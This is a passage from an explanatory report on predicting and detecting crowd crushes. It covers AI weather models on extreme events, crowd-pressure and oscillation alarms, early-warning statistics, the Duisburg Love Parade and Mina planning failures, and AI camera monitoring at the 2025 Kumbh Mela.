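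The result depends partly on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 records appeared in both. With the second reconstruction, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and for some forecasts the physics-based ensemble was better. When forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, though by a smaller margin of 7 to 10 per cent for forecasts three days ahead. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

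Wessel and colleagues' objection weakens the claim that AI models generally fail on record-breaking weather, but not the result from Sun and colleagues. Sun and colleagues trained all their networks the same way, so averaging cannot explain why only the one trained without strong storms failed so badly. A local heat record is also a milder test, because air a degree hotter than ever before in one place may behave much like hot air from elsewhere in the network's training data.

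### Good hurricane forecasts, and the storms behind them

AI models now predict the paths of real tropical storms very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested the same two DeepMind models, FGN and GenCast, on storms from 2025. FGN forecast a storm's position better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent.

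These successes do not contradict Sun and colleagues, because the models had trained on strong storms from before 2025. Both models learned from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather from which Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms for their experiment. When DeepMind introduced an experimental cyclone model in June 2025, it said it had trained the model on reconstructions of past global weather and on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones from the previous 45 years.

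*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, found that models trained specifically for extreme events clearly outperformed those trained only on global weather. Most of the models it tested, including physics-based ones, had little or no ability to forecast rapid intensification, in which a storm becomes much stronger within about a day.

A storm's path is also easier to predict than its strength, because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. In the test by Chalumeau and colleagues, both DeepMind models predicted peak winds that were too weak, while those predicted by the physics-based ensemble were closer to the reference data.

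Part of the problem may be the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. DeepMind later trained both models further on data with stronger winds, but the storms they predicted still resembled those in ERA5. Many examples of an extreme event are therefore not enough if the data underestimate how extreme it was. Crowd researchers could face the same problem, because tracking software works worst in the densest crowds.

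### What this means for crowds

The networks in the last section resemble the weather model trained without strong storms, and good scores on ordinary crowds would not show whether they fail at high densities. The results from different oceans give some reason to hope that recordings of packed but safe crowds, such as those in Pamplona, might help a network predict a packed crowd elsewhere.

However, high density may be no better a guide than low pressure was for storms. A network trained on people standing and celebrating in a square may be no use for predicting the movement of pilgrims pushing towards a bridge.

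A press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, suggests three ways to improve AI weather models: adding simulated extremes to the training data, using training methods from extreme value statistics, and combining AI with physics. Simulated extremes make sense for weather because meteorologists have tested the underlying equations in both calm and stormy conditions. For crowds, the simulated disasters would have to come from models that differ on whether friction, repulsion or balance is responsible. A network trained on Golas and colleagues' simulations would learn that friction matters because Golas and colleagues built friction into them.

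Crowd researchers could instead copy Sun and colleagues' experiment. They could train one network on the Pamplona recordings from before the loops begin and another on complete recordings, then test both on a year left out of both training sets. If only the second network predicted the loops, that would show that data from ordinary densities are not enough to predict them, even when the place and the occasion stay the same.

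## Warning signs in live video

A monitoring system can try to detect when a crowd is leaving the ordinary regime, in which people still choose where to walk. This is easier than forecasting a crush, because the change has already begun and cameras can film it, but it leaves staff less time to act. At Mina, one signal came 35 minutes before the accident and a more specific one came about ten minutes before.

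### Counting heads

The simplest alarm goes off when density passes a fixed value. According to *Saving Human Lives* (2014), stop-and-go waves tend to appear above a local density of 2 to 4 people per square metre, and turbulent motion above 4 to 7, depending on body size. No single threshold suits every crowd, because one at the bottom of these ranges would cause many false alarms and one at the top could trigger the alarm too late.

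Johansson and colleagues recommend an average density of no more than 4 people per square metre, because the highest local density is about twice the average.

An alarm of this kind depends on an accurate count. The camera at Mina stood on a 35-metre pole and pointed almost straight down, so people rarely hid one another, but each head covered only 15 to 25 pixels. The software searched every frame for round shapes, checked them with a neural network, and gave more weight to heads it found in several frames in a row. To test the software, two people independently watched five-second clips of a street full of pilgrims, played at a tenth of normal speed, and counted everyone who crossed a line. With one clip every ten minutes, the automatic counts typically differed from the manual ones by 12 per cent, though part of the difference came from real variation in the flow between clips.

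Umbrellas make camera counts less accurate as a crowd gets denser. Many pilgrims carried umbrellas against the sun, each with a radius of about 50 centimetres. One umbrella covers 1.6 people at a density of 2 per square metre and 4.7 people at a density of 6. If 2 per cent of the crowd carry one, the camera misses 3 per cent of the people at the lower density and 9 per cent at the higher. Johansson and colleagues could correct the average for this, but a spot under an umbrella still looked empty. They discarded the lowest 95 per cent of their local density readings, because simulations suggested that the rest were close to the truth. The share of pilgrims with umbrellas also quadrupled in the hour before noon, so a correction that worked at eleven would have been wrong at twelve.

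Newer neural networks count people better, but they may need examples from the site. In Pamplona, Gu and colleagues used a network already trained on 300 images of dense crowds, then trained it further on four images from their own footage, marking every head by hand. Its error of less than 5 per cent is for the total count across the whole picture. A missed head in one corner and a false one in another cancel out in that total, but they distort the local densities that matter most.

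Mobile phone networks can count people without any camera. Liang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster*, used such data to study the fatal crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, on 29 October 2022. More than 38,000 people were in the neighbourhood that night, over three times the average for the month. In two of the three areas they examined, the count was 380 and 650 per cent above average. Because each base station covers a large area, the data could show that Itaewon was unusually full but not that the danger lay in one alley less than four metres wide. People in the crowd could identify the alley, and the first call warning the police about crushing there came at 18:34, nearly four hours before the first report of the accident.

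Even perfect counts would not be enough at a very large event. At Mina, density was high almost everywhere in the picture, and Johansson and colleagues write that earlier warning systems had given continuous alarms. Security staff cannot be everywhere, so they need a signal that also shows where to go.

### Falling flow and crowd pressure

A fall in flow is the earliest such signal from Mina. The average flow dropped below 0.8 people per metre of width per second when the stop-and-go waves began, 35 minutes before the accident. An alarm based on flow must also account for density, because flow is just as low in a nearly empty corridor.

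Johansson and colleagues think staff should act by this stage at the latest. They also suggest that people watch the video in fast-forward, which makes the waves easy to see, instead of relying on an automatic alarm.

Crowd pressure is meant to detect the next stage, in which the crowd throws people in all directions. Helbing and colleagues define it as

P = ρ × Var(v)

where ρ is the density and Var(v) is the variance of the local velocity, which measures how much the velocity differs from place to place or from moment to moment. The unit is "per second squared". At a density of 8 people per square metre, P reaches 0.02 when velocities typically differ from the average by 5 centimetres per second. At Mina, it passed 0.02 at about 12:19, when the irregular motion set in. A related pair of measures, based on how far people moved and how much their speeds varied, gave its first warning at 12:16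 and peaked at 12:27, a minute before the accident (Helbing and colleagues, in *Crowd turbulence*).

Crowd pressure probably rises with the force on people's chests, but it is a different quantity. Liang and colleagues use the same name for a force that reached 1,961 newtons per metre in their simulation of the Itaewon alley, so their numbers cannot be compared with those from Mina.

The measure can distinguish a packed crowd from a busy one because of how the software calculates velocity. At each point, it takes a weighted average of the velocities of people nearby, over a range set by a smoothing radius R. In an ordinary crowd, people walk at slightly different speeds independently, so most of the differences cancel out in the average. In a packed crowd, a push carries neighbours in the same direction, so the movement remains in the average.

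The result therefore depends heavily on R. Suppose people are strolling in the same direction and their speeds vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres per second, the value Johansson and colleagues used in their simulations. A rough calculation then gives P = 0.26²/(2πR²) at any density.

| Smoothing radius R (metres) | Crowd pressure of the same harmless crowd (per second squared) |
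| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.003 |

If the radius were half a metre, this crowd would be at twice the Mina threshold, although nobody is in danger. An operator who copied 0.02 into other software could get constant alarms or none. Johansson and colleagues warn that the flow and pressure thresholds need calibrating for each measurement method, and perhaps for each kind of crowd.

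Both thresholds also come from a single accident. Helbing and colleagues report that it began when the pressure peaked, but an operator watching a rising curve cannot tell where the curve will peak. Their map of crowd pressure highlights the area where the first people fell, while their maps of density, compression and rotation do not. However, the pressure map averages over the 45 minutes up to 12:30, including the first two minutes of the accident, when fallen people were themselves disturbing the crowd. It does not show how early an operator could have used pressure to identify that area. The paper also gives no figure for the lower pressure in 2005, the year without an accident, so readers cannot tell whether an alarm set at 0.02 would have gone off that year.

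### Detecting the loops

Gu and colleagues propose watching for the slow rhythm they discovered in Pamplona. Their software applies a Fourier transform to three minutes of the crowd's velocity at each point, which splits the movement into oscillations of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. The software squares these strengths and averages them over the whole plaza, then moves the three-minute window forward by one second and repeats the calculation. Once the crowd begins to move in loops, a peak appears at the frequency of the loops.

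The order of the steps matters. If half the groups in the square are circling clockwise and half anticlockwise, their velocities partly cancel out when averaged over the square, but the squared strengths add up because they are all positive.

The software measures velocities by comparing patches of the image, each about 1.5 metres wide, so it does not have to track or count individuals. A patch of heads and shoulders has enough texture to show which way it is moving. An oblique camera angle distorts speeds and distances but not the time a loop takes, so the method can work on uncorrected video. According to Gu and colleagues, the peak is already clear while people are being moved by less than the width of a body.

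The main drawback is delay. Three minutes of video contain ten loops of 18 seconds, enough to distinguish them from loops of 16 or 20 seconds. But at Mina only nine minutes passed between the start of irregular motion and the accident, so waiting three minutes would have used up a third of that time. Loops are faster in narrower spaces, so a shorter window would be enough there. Technical problems can also interfere. In 2019, the edge of a building's shadow looked like movement, and the cameras overheated and restarted about every 30 seconds, before the crowd could complete two loops. The researchers also had to mask out flags and balloons every year.

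Gu and colleagues checked their method on two clips of the Love Parade in Duisburg, which they chose because they could see the crowd moving strongly in them. They showed that the method finds a rhythm in motion that a person has already noticed. They did not test whether it would have raised the alarm earlier, or stayed silent during calmer parts of the recording, so the check is little evidence of how well the alarm would have worked there.

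In Pamplona, the alarm would have gone off in all four years that Gu and colleagues filmed, and nobody died. A safety officer could reasonably call these false alarms. The researchers can reply that the alarm marks the moment when hundreds of people start to move without anyone controlling them. By that definition, all four alarms were correct, whether or not anybody was hurt.

The reply is fair, but it limits what staff can do with the alarm. It could justify slowing entry or opening a side street, which would disrupt little if the crowd turned out to be safe. It could not justify evacuating the square every 6 July, and staff who had to do so would soon ignore it. A crowd may also be unsafe when there is no alarm, since not every dense crowd moves in loops.

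### Slower recovery before a transition

All these signals appear once the crowd has started to change. Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for a sign that comes before a transition. The best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl flattens, the ball returns more slowly and wanders further while still in the bowl.

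Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the simplest version as

dy = −αy dt + σ dW

where y is the distance from the resting state, α is the rate of recovery and the last term stands for random nudges of strength σ. The variance of y is σ²/(2α). If α falls from 1 to 0.1 per second, recovery takes ten times as long and the variance grows tenfold. Successive readings also become more alike, because the system has hardly moved back between them. For readings one second apart, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation without knowing what is flattening the bowl.

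In theory, this should work in Pamplona. In the equations Gu and colleagues derived, a shove dies out below the threshold, but more slowly as the crowd approaches it. A camera might detect this slowing before the density reaches 4 people per square metre. But the measured movement stayed weak and steady until the transition, with no obvious early warning, though noise could have hidden a slight rise. Correlation between successive readings may also be the wrong thing to measure here. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that the simple equation cannot represent a system that is about to oscillate, and the crowd in Pamplona does oscillate.

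The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly and steadily towards the transition, that random disturbances are small, and that there are enough data to see a trend. A festival square that fills over two hours may meet the first condition, but a passage does not if people suddenly push into it to get out of the rain, as visitors reportedly did in Kolkata. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) adds that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, while others slow down and never shift. The closest application to crowds so far seems to be *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic* (2024), which looks for critical slowing down at the onset of road congestion.

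Neural networks can search for subtler patterns than variance and correlation. Bury, Sujith and colleagues trained one on many simulated transitions in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). It needed no data from the system it was meant to monitor, because many different systems behave alike close to a transition. It detected more transitions than the standard indicators, with fewer false alarms. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues took a similar approach in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022) and tested their network on real cases, from abrupt climate change to collapsing animal populations. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023), by Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, extended the method to systems that change in separate steps and used experimental as well as simulated data.

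Such a detector would be attractive for crowds because nobody could train it on hundreds of filmed crushes. But Du Plessis and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that these networks still tend to raise false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Some also give a probability of 100 per cent well before the transition, which makes little sense if somebody could still change the outcome, for example by closing a gate. A detector for crowds would need many examples of squares that filled and emptied without incident to learn that a growing crowd does not always lead to disaster.

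### When researchers study only the disasters

A signal that appeared before every known disaster may still be a poor warning, because it may appear just as often when no disaster follows. Choosing cases by their outcome can also create the signal, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a critical level. They kept conditions constant, so the 266 populations that collapsed did so by chance.

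Boettiger and Hastings then examined the period before each collapse, as a researcher with historical records would. Rising variance and correlation were more common in these 266 cases than in the simulations as a whole, because a healthy population reaches the critical level only through a run of bad steps in the same direction, and such a run looks like slower recovery. At the moment of the supposed warning, a population in that state was still more likely to recover than to die out, but a researcher who had records of only the collapsed populations would conclude that the warning signs worked.

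Despite this bias, crowd pressure reflects a real danger. Irregular motion knocks people over, and the crowd at Mina was under growing strain from a bottleneck. But because of how researchers choose their material, they cannot say how often the warning would be wrong. In *Microscopic dynamics at the Running of the Bulls*, for example, Cornes, Frank and Dorso (2022) multiplied each runner's speed by the difference between the number of people within a metre in front and the number within a metre behind. A value of about 4, such as a speed of 2 metres per second and a difference of two people, seemed to signal an imminent fall. They set this threshold after studying three videos from Pamplona's 2013 bull run, all of which showed somebody falling.

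Better evidence may already exist for Mina. Twelve cameras filmed the pilgrimage over three days, but the published pressure curve covers only 45 minutes from one camera, at the place where people died. Johansson and colleagues also saw stop-and-go waves and turbulent motion in recordings from other places. If they calculated crowd pressure for all the footage, they could count how often it passed 0.02 without an accident, and so how often staff would have had to respond to a false alarm. The count would not show how often the alarm catches a disaster, because there was only one.

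Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, in which researchers see every outcome and not just the collapses. The Pamplona recordings come closest to this because Gu and colleagues decided to film before they knew what would happen. In every one of those recordings, the alarm goes off and no disaster follows.

### Has anyone tested a signal in advance?

Researchers do not seem to have published any test in which they fixed a signal and its threshold before an event, ran the system live on a dense crowd, and then reported every alarm and every outcome. The organisers at Mina introduced automatic counting for the next pilgrimage, which passed safely. But they also changed the routes and the timetable, so the safe outcome is little evidence that the counting helped.

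Other measures have been tested less rigorously. Feliciani and Nishinari describe two in *Investigation of pedestrian evacuation scenarios through congestion level and crowd danger* (2020). Congestion level measures how smoothly people are moving and identifies places where they cannot form orderly streams. Crowd danger, also called intrinsic risk, is meant to measure how dangerous the movement itself is. In larger scenarios, neither measure tracked density or flow. Without accident data, we cannot tell whether they detect a danger that a head count misses or measure something unrelated to accidents.

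Zanlungo, Feliciani and colleagues (2023), in *A pure number to assess “congestion” in pedestrian crowds*, developed the idea into a number without units that stays low as long as people move in a regular way, even in a dense crowd. They applied it to simulations, to volunteers whose paths crossed, and to data from the world's busiest railway station, but people could still walk in all of these conditions. Nakayama and Onishi (2025), in *Quantifying Risk in Crowds*, calculate a risk score directly from video. Their software must first detect each head and track it from frame to frame, so the score may be least reliable in the most dangerous crowds.

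For a live test, researchers would have to fix the alarm threshold, the smoothing radius, the camera position and, as Du Plessis and colleagues stress, a time limit, because nobody can disprove a warning that something will happen eventually. They would also have to define what the alarm predicts. They can check in Pamplona every 6 July whether an alarm correctly predicts that people will lose control of their movement within ten minutes. If the alarm predicts deaths instead, a festival without deaths can only show that it was wrong, and researchers would need real disasters to find out whether it is ever right.

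## Planning models at Duisburg and Mina

Planners have far more time than control-room staff. Months before an event, they can still move a fence, add an entrance or refuse a permit. For the Love Parade in Duisburg on 24 July 2010, the planners also had a crowd simulation and a physicist's review of it. A crush at the event killed 21 people and injured more than 500.

The organiser, Lopavent, fenced in the site, a disused freight yard between a railway and a motorway. Visitors entered a road tunnel from either end, met in the middle and walked up a ramp to the festival. They were supposed to leave through the same tunnel. A smaller side ramp was meant as an additional exit, but hardly anyone used it.

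### What the planners simulated

Five weeks after the disaster, while under heavy criticism, the city of Duisburg published its own account of the preparations, *Sachverhaltsbericht zum Verwaltungshandeln der Stadt anlässlich der Loveparade* (2010). According to it, the simulation arose from a problem with emergency exits. State rules required 1.2 metres of escape route width for every 600 people at an open-air venue, or 440 metres for 220,000 visitors. The organiser could show only 154.8 metres.

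The rule assumes a site empties in six minutes, so it allows for 83 people per metre of width per minute. At that rate, 220,000 people would have needed 17 minutes to get out through the existing exits.

On 18 June the organiser told the city that it could not provide 440 metres. The head of the city's security department replied that the mayor wanted the event and that everyone had to find a solution. His colleague in charge of urban development wrote on the minutes that he refused all responsibility. A week later, the organiser's fire-safety consultant suggested using an escape simulation to justify the narrower exits. The company TraffGo HT delivered one on 13 July, 11 days before the festival.

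The simulation therefore had to show whether people could escape the site quickly enough through about a third of the required width. TraffGo HT found that they could. The building authority made the study part of the permit, which it issued the day before the event.

The study included the tunnel, and one scenario had 250,000 people leaving through it at the end of the festival. For the arriving streams that would meet there, TraffGo HT assumed that everyone would keep walking, and it left out a stream that might cross their path. Stewards would have to keep people moving and prevent the crossing. Under these assumptions, the tunnel appeared unproblematic. The company stated its assumptions openly and advised that staff should divert people rather than stop them if they began to crowd together.

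The city had asked Michael Schreckenberg, a traffic physicist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, to check the study. He wrote on 16 July that the results were realistic for the cases described and that the risk of an evacuation was acceptable, but that the entrance through the tunnel needed closer examination in any case. TraffGo HT added a supplement that day on how people would behave in a thunderstorm. Helbing and Mukerji point out in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012) that the study did not examine normal entry and exit in detail.

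The planners had considered overcrowding. In June, their safety group called for "no stagnation in the tunnel", then marked the item as done because the organiser's safety concept provided for closing the gates. In July, the police held a five-hour workshop on 15 emergencies, from bomb threats to heat. The warning measure for an overfull site was the percentage of the space in use. On the day, that figure never went above about 80 per cent, according to Stadt Duisburg. It was an average over the whole site, so it could not show the crowding on the ramp.

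### The capacity sum

G. Keith Still, a British crowd-safety expert, examined normal entry and exit in a report dated December 2011, which Helbing and Mukerji summarise. Two triangular fence structures had narrowed the usable width of the main ramp to 10.59 metres. Still took 82 people per metre per minute as the highest acceptable flow. The ramp could then handle

10.59 × 82 × 60 ≈ 52,100 people per hour

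in both directions together. The organiser's own forecast was far higher.

| Hour | Expected to enter | Expected to leave | Total | Compared with 52,100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 to 15:00 | 55,000 | 10,000 | 65,000 | 1.2 times |
| 15:00 to 16:00 | 55,000 | 50,000 | 105,000 | 2.0 times |
| 16:00 to 17:00 | 55,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 times |
| 17:00 to 18:00 | 90,000 | 55,000 | 145,000 | 2.8 times |

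The busiest hour would have required a ramp 29.5 metres wide, but the ramp was only 26 metres wide even without fences. Sending everyone who was leaving by the side ramp would not have solved the problem, because 90,000 people would still have come up the main ramp between 17:00 and 18:00.

Still's limit equals a flow of 1.37 people per metre per second, slightly above the peak of Weidmann's curve. According to that curve, at most 46,700 people per hour could pass through the gap between the fences.

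The entrance gates were also too small. Land NRW, the state government, gives the planned capacity of each of the two gates as 30,000 people per hour. With 90,000 arrivals in an hour, 30,000 people would have been stuck outside by the end of it. Anyone with the forecast could have calculated this weeks before the festival.

### What happened on the ramp

Fewer people used the ramp than forecast. From surveillance video, Helbing and Mukerji report that 450 to 750 people per minute entered between 15:00 and 15:40, while 40 to 250 left. The midpoints of these ranges give a combined flow of about 44,700 people per hour, which is below Still's limit. Helbing and Mukerji estimate that the actual flows were 30 to 50 per cent below the forecast and that the number of people on the site peaked at about 175,000, well short of the permitted 250,000. Railway figures also suggest a smaller crowd than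 the million or more that the media had reported. Trains brought 105,000 people to Duisburg between 9:00 and 14:00, according to Oberhagemann's *Analyse der Besucherzahlen und der Ereignisse auf der Rampe* (2010).

The narrow gap did not jam first. The video shows no significant queue in front of it until 16:02, when the police began to control the flow there. If the gap had been overloaded earlier, a queue would already have formed.

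People were queuing further up, where the ramp met the festival ground, and congestion began there around 14:15. New arrivals stopped to watch the parade, music trucks passed close by, and people leaving crossed the path of those arriving. According to Sieben and Seyfried, who draw on the expert report for the later trial, the plans showed at least 45 metres of free width at this spot, but temporary fences had reduced it to 28 metres.

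Even 28 metres should have been enough by Still's method. At 82 people per metre per minute, nearly 138,000 people per hour could have passed, about three times as many as were using the ramp. But the method assumes that people keep walking, and these people stopped or got in each other's way. The missing 17 metres made the jam worse, but a capacity calculation for the head of the ramp would not have predicted the jam.

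The organiser had expected the trucks to draw visitors away from the ramp. Instead, the crowd slowed the trucks, which then blocked more of the people trying to get in. The crowd manager wanted help from the police but had trouble reaching them. The organiser later said that the liaison officer had no working radio or mobile phone. The site also had no working loudspeaker system to tell visitors what was going on.

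Shortly before 16:00, the police formed three cordons, one in each arm of the tunnel and one halfway up the ramp. They placed the third at a narrow gap between fences because the line to hold there was short. Some of these fences had kept trespassers out before the festival and no longer had a purpose, but nobody had removed them. Building inspectors had noticed fences on the lower ramp three days earlier, and the organiser had promised to remove them.

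The police and the crowd manager had decided to close the outer gates as well, so that the ramp could clear. But the crowds outside became dangerously dense, and the western gate stayed open for most of the next hour. The eastern cordon in the tunnel gave way at about 16:15 and the western one at about 16:20. Thousands of people then walked onto the ramp from below, while the third cordon still blocked the way up. When that cordon broke up at about 16:24, people entering and people leaving stood face to face, and neither group could move.

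People died lower down, between the tunnel and a narrow staircase that many saw as their only way out. They died of chest compression, and Stol.it's *Loveparade-Opfer starben alle an Brustquetschungen* corrected early news stories that most of them had fallen to their deaths.

### Three explanations

In Still's view, the disaster was foreseeable because the forecast flows were far greater than the ramp could safely carry. Helbing and Mukerji object that the actual flows stayed below the forecast and that the gap between forecast and capacity did not trigger the crush. They are right about where the problem began, but the low flows do not show that the site was large enough. At 13:00, staff closed 10 of the 16 entry lanes at each gate, and by 15:00 they had closed as many as they could. The ramp was less busy than forecast partly because thousands of people were waiting outside. Those people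 later put so much pressure on the gates that staff had to let them in. Still's calculation correctly showed that there would be too many people for the entrance, although they first got stuck somewhere else.

Helbing and Mukerji attribute the disaster to several failures that made one another worse. Closing a gate relieved the ramp but endangered the people outside the gate, and opening it did the reverse. This explains how a crowd smaller than forecast could still jam, but a similar explanation can be written after almost any disaster, and a planner cannot use it to decide which of the many small failures to prevent. Helbing and Mukerji also had to rely on public documents and videos, and Sieben and Seyfried point out that their analysis left out the narrowed head of the ramp.

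Jürgen Gerlach, a traffic engineer, had far more material to work with as the court's expert. His report runs to more than 3,800 pages and includes extensive simulations of how the police cordons affected the flows of people, according to Landgericht Duisburg (2018), the regional court. A picture published by his university, Bergische Universität Wuppertal, shows a simulation of people arriving, staying and leaving at about 16:45, when the waves in the crowd were at their worst. Engineers could therefore simulate traffic in both directions, but there is no sign in the published record that anyone did so in this detail before the festival.

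Gerlach and Seyfried conclude in *Lessons learned and consequences from the Love Parade Disaster Duisburg 2010* that the site was unsuitable for both the expected and the actual flows. The two entrances and the head of the ramp were far too narrow, and jams were to be expected at all three. They judge that by the day of the festival, staff could do little or nothing to prevent a disaster. This last judgement is hard to test, but the dilemma at the gates supports it.

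Gerlach and Seyfried also explain why so many professionals missed the problem. In 2010 no technical rules existed for checking whether a site could cope with an event running normally. The existing rules dealt mainly with emergencies, so the building authority asked for proof that people could escape, and the organiser bought a simulation to provide it. The missing rules only partly excuse the oversight, because Schreckenberg had asked for a closer look at the tunnel and the organiser had the hourly forecast. The organiser had sent that forecast to the city in confidence, because the low visitor numbers could have embarrassed the festival.

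German engineers have since published recommendations for normal operation. They advise planners to forecast arrivals and departures in steps of 15 to 60 minutes and to design footpaths for the busiest two minutes. An hourly average can hide a dangerous peak. In Duisburg, the number of people entering per minute varied by a factor of 1.7 within 40 minutes.

### The trial

Prosecutors charged ten employees of the city and the organiser in February 2014. Two years later, the Duisburg regional court refused to open a trial. It considered the evidence insufficient and rejected Still's report, on which the prosecutors had relied, as seriously flawed. A higher court overturned the decision, and the trial began in December 2017.

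After 96 days of hearings, the presiding judge described the disaster as extremely complex, with many people and institutions involved (Landgericht Duisburg, 2019). The court dropped the case against seven defendants in February 2019 and against the other three in May 2020, shortly before the time limit for a verdict was due to expire. Gerlach's findings are the most thorough explanation available, but they are an expert's opinion, and no court has ruled on who was responsible.

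### What changed at Mina

Saudi authorities reorganised the stoning ritual at Mina within a year of the January 2006 crush, which killed more than 340 people. Helbing and colleagues list the main changes. They were describing their own project, as they had recommended many of the changes and one of the researchers worked for the ministry involved.

Pilgrims throw pebbles at three pillars. The authorities had the pillars rebuilt in a long elliptical shape, which was Still's idea, so that more people could reach them at once. They made two-way streets one-way, cleared campers from the routes, and redesigned the square in front of the bridge so that crowds could not collect there. Security forces could now direct people to the ground floor or to either of two ramps leading to the first floor. Software counted pilgrims in the surveillance video to show how full each part was.

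A computer program also assigned routes and times to registered groups. Up to 3 million pilgrims performed the ritual within 24 hours, and on the day of the 2006 crush about two thirds of the pilgrims came within seven hours. If that was 2 million people, about 286,000 arrived per hour, and at Still's limit the entrances would have needed a total width of 58 metres. If 3 million people came at an even rate over 24 hours, 25 metres would be enough. No real schedule can spread people so evenly, but moving even some of them out of the busiest hours would reduce the width needed by many metres.

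The next pilgrimage, at the turn of 2006 to 2007, passed safely, with comfortable and continuous flows, even though there were considerably more pilgrims than the year before and nobody had experience with the new arrangements. One safe year proves little, since 2005 had also been safe under the old arrangements. The longer record is more convincing. Fatal crushes occurred at the stoning site in at least four of the nine pilgrimages from 1998 to January 2006, and in none of the next nine. If the risk had stayed at four in nine, the chance of nine safe pilgrimages in a row would have been about 1 in 200.

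The redesign very probably saved lives, but it is harder to say how much the models contributed, because a larger bridge with several floors opened during the same years. Still, the planners at Mina had worked out how many people would pass each point in normal operation, which nobody did properly in Duisburg.

### The crush of 2015

On 24 September 2015, a crush in Mina killed far more people than the one in 2006. It happened where Street 204 meets Street 223, among the pilgrims' tents and some distance from the bridge. Saudi Arabia reported 769 deaths and never raised that figure. The Associated Press added up the deaths announced by more than 30 of the pilgrims' home countries and reached more than 2,400. The higher number is more plausible because it is based on each country's count of its own dead.

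The cause is much less clear. Saudi officials said that two large groups of pilgrims had met at the junction, and the health minister suggested that some had not followed instructions. Iran, which lost more than 400 citizens, blamed Saudi mismanagement. Some survivors spoke of closed roads. The Saudi government ordered an inquiry but does not seem to have published its findings. Nobody has published an analysis of video from the junction comparable to the one from 2006, so nobody outside the inquiry can say how dense the crowd was or how it moved.

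There also seems to be no public record of how the authorities used the scheduling program that morning. The program could have scheduled both groups to be at the junction at the same time. The groups could also have left at the wrong times or found their assigned route closed. Unregistered pilgrims would not have been in the schedule.

Helbing and colleagues had warned in their paper on the 2006 crush that a bigger bridge would require new measures to avoid bottlenecks elsewhere. When a bridge can carry more people per hour, planners can send more people per hour through the streets leading to it. This may have caused the 2015 crush, but the only public evidence for it is where the crush happened.

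### Wrong question, wrong inputs or wrong regime

A planning model can fail because planners use it to answer the wrong question, its inputs are wrong, or the crowd reaches conditions the model does not describe. These failures need different remedies. For example, better equations for packed crowds would not help a planner who has simulated only an evacuation.

The evidence that a study addressed the wrong question is strongest at Duisburg. The city needed to know whether people could get in and out on an ordinary afternoon, but the study examined whether they could escape from the site. It may well have been right that they could, and nobody died trying to evacuate.

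Some inputs were wrong too. The plans did not show the fences on the ramp, and the head of the ramp was 17 metres narrower than planned. The most harmful input was probably the assumption that everyone would keep walking. The visitor forecast was too high, but that error should have made the planners more careful.

The models' being built for the wrong regime explains less of what went wrong. By the time people were dying, the crowd was in the dense regime, and a model of walking people could not have described its movements, including the oscillations later found in the video. But the jams began while people could still choose where to go, and the planners could have foreseen some of them with the rules for ordinary crowds. A model of the dense regime could have shown how little time the police had once the cordons were in place, but only if someone had thought to simulate cordons.

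The 2006 crush at Mina is the strongest evidence that models built on ordinary crowds can fail in extreme ones, because neither the standard curves nor the simulations of the time matched the motion measured in the video. For the 2015 crush, the public evidence does not establish whether planners used a model outside the conditions it was built for, asked it the wrong question, or gave it the wrong inputs. If the schedule covered the bridge but not the streets, that would suggest the wrong question. If groups ignored their assigned times, that would suggest wrong inputs.

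The planners who redesigned Mina after 2006 introduced one-way streets and a timetable, which were meant to keep the crowd thin enough for people to keep walking. Ordinary flow calculations are reliable at those densities, so the planners did not need a model that could reproduce the crush, and they did not have one. The calculations can help keep a crowd from becoming too dense, but only while pilgrims and staff follow the plan.

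## AI crowd monitoring at real events

Because people do not always follow the plan, organisers also watch the crowd live. AI cameras can help prevent a crush only if the software detects the crowding, the alert reaches somebody, that person believes it and decides what to do, and staff are able to move people.

If each step works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works 59 per cent of the time. If a staff shortage means the last step works only two times out of ten, the figure drops to 13 per cent, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 15 per cent.

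### Prayagraj, January 2025

The Maha Kumbh Mela is a Hindu bathing festival that takes place every 12 years at Prayagraj, in northern India, where the Ganges and Yamuna rivers meet. In 2025 it ran from 13 January to 26 February, and the authorities expected at least 400 million people.

The Tribune's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Maha Kumbh* reports that about 250 of some 2,750 cameras used AI, while DW puts the number at more than 300. By either count, about nine in ten cameras had no AI and could reveal a problem only if someone was watching the feed.

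The system measured density at the bathing steps, the number of people entering per minute and the build-up at key junctions, and it sounded an alarm when part of the crowd became too dense. In Gulf News' *India uses AI to stop stampedes at Kumbh Mela*, published before the crush, police explained that they counted heads or torsos where a camera could not see whole bodies. They added up the figures from the entrances, estimated the rest by interpolation and compared the total with data from railway and bus operators. This method can give a good total for a whole festival and still miss a jam between two cameras. According to ThePrint's *No more ‘guesstimates’*, published ten days before the crush, more than 400 people in each of four control centres watched the screens so they could alert staff on the ground.

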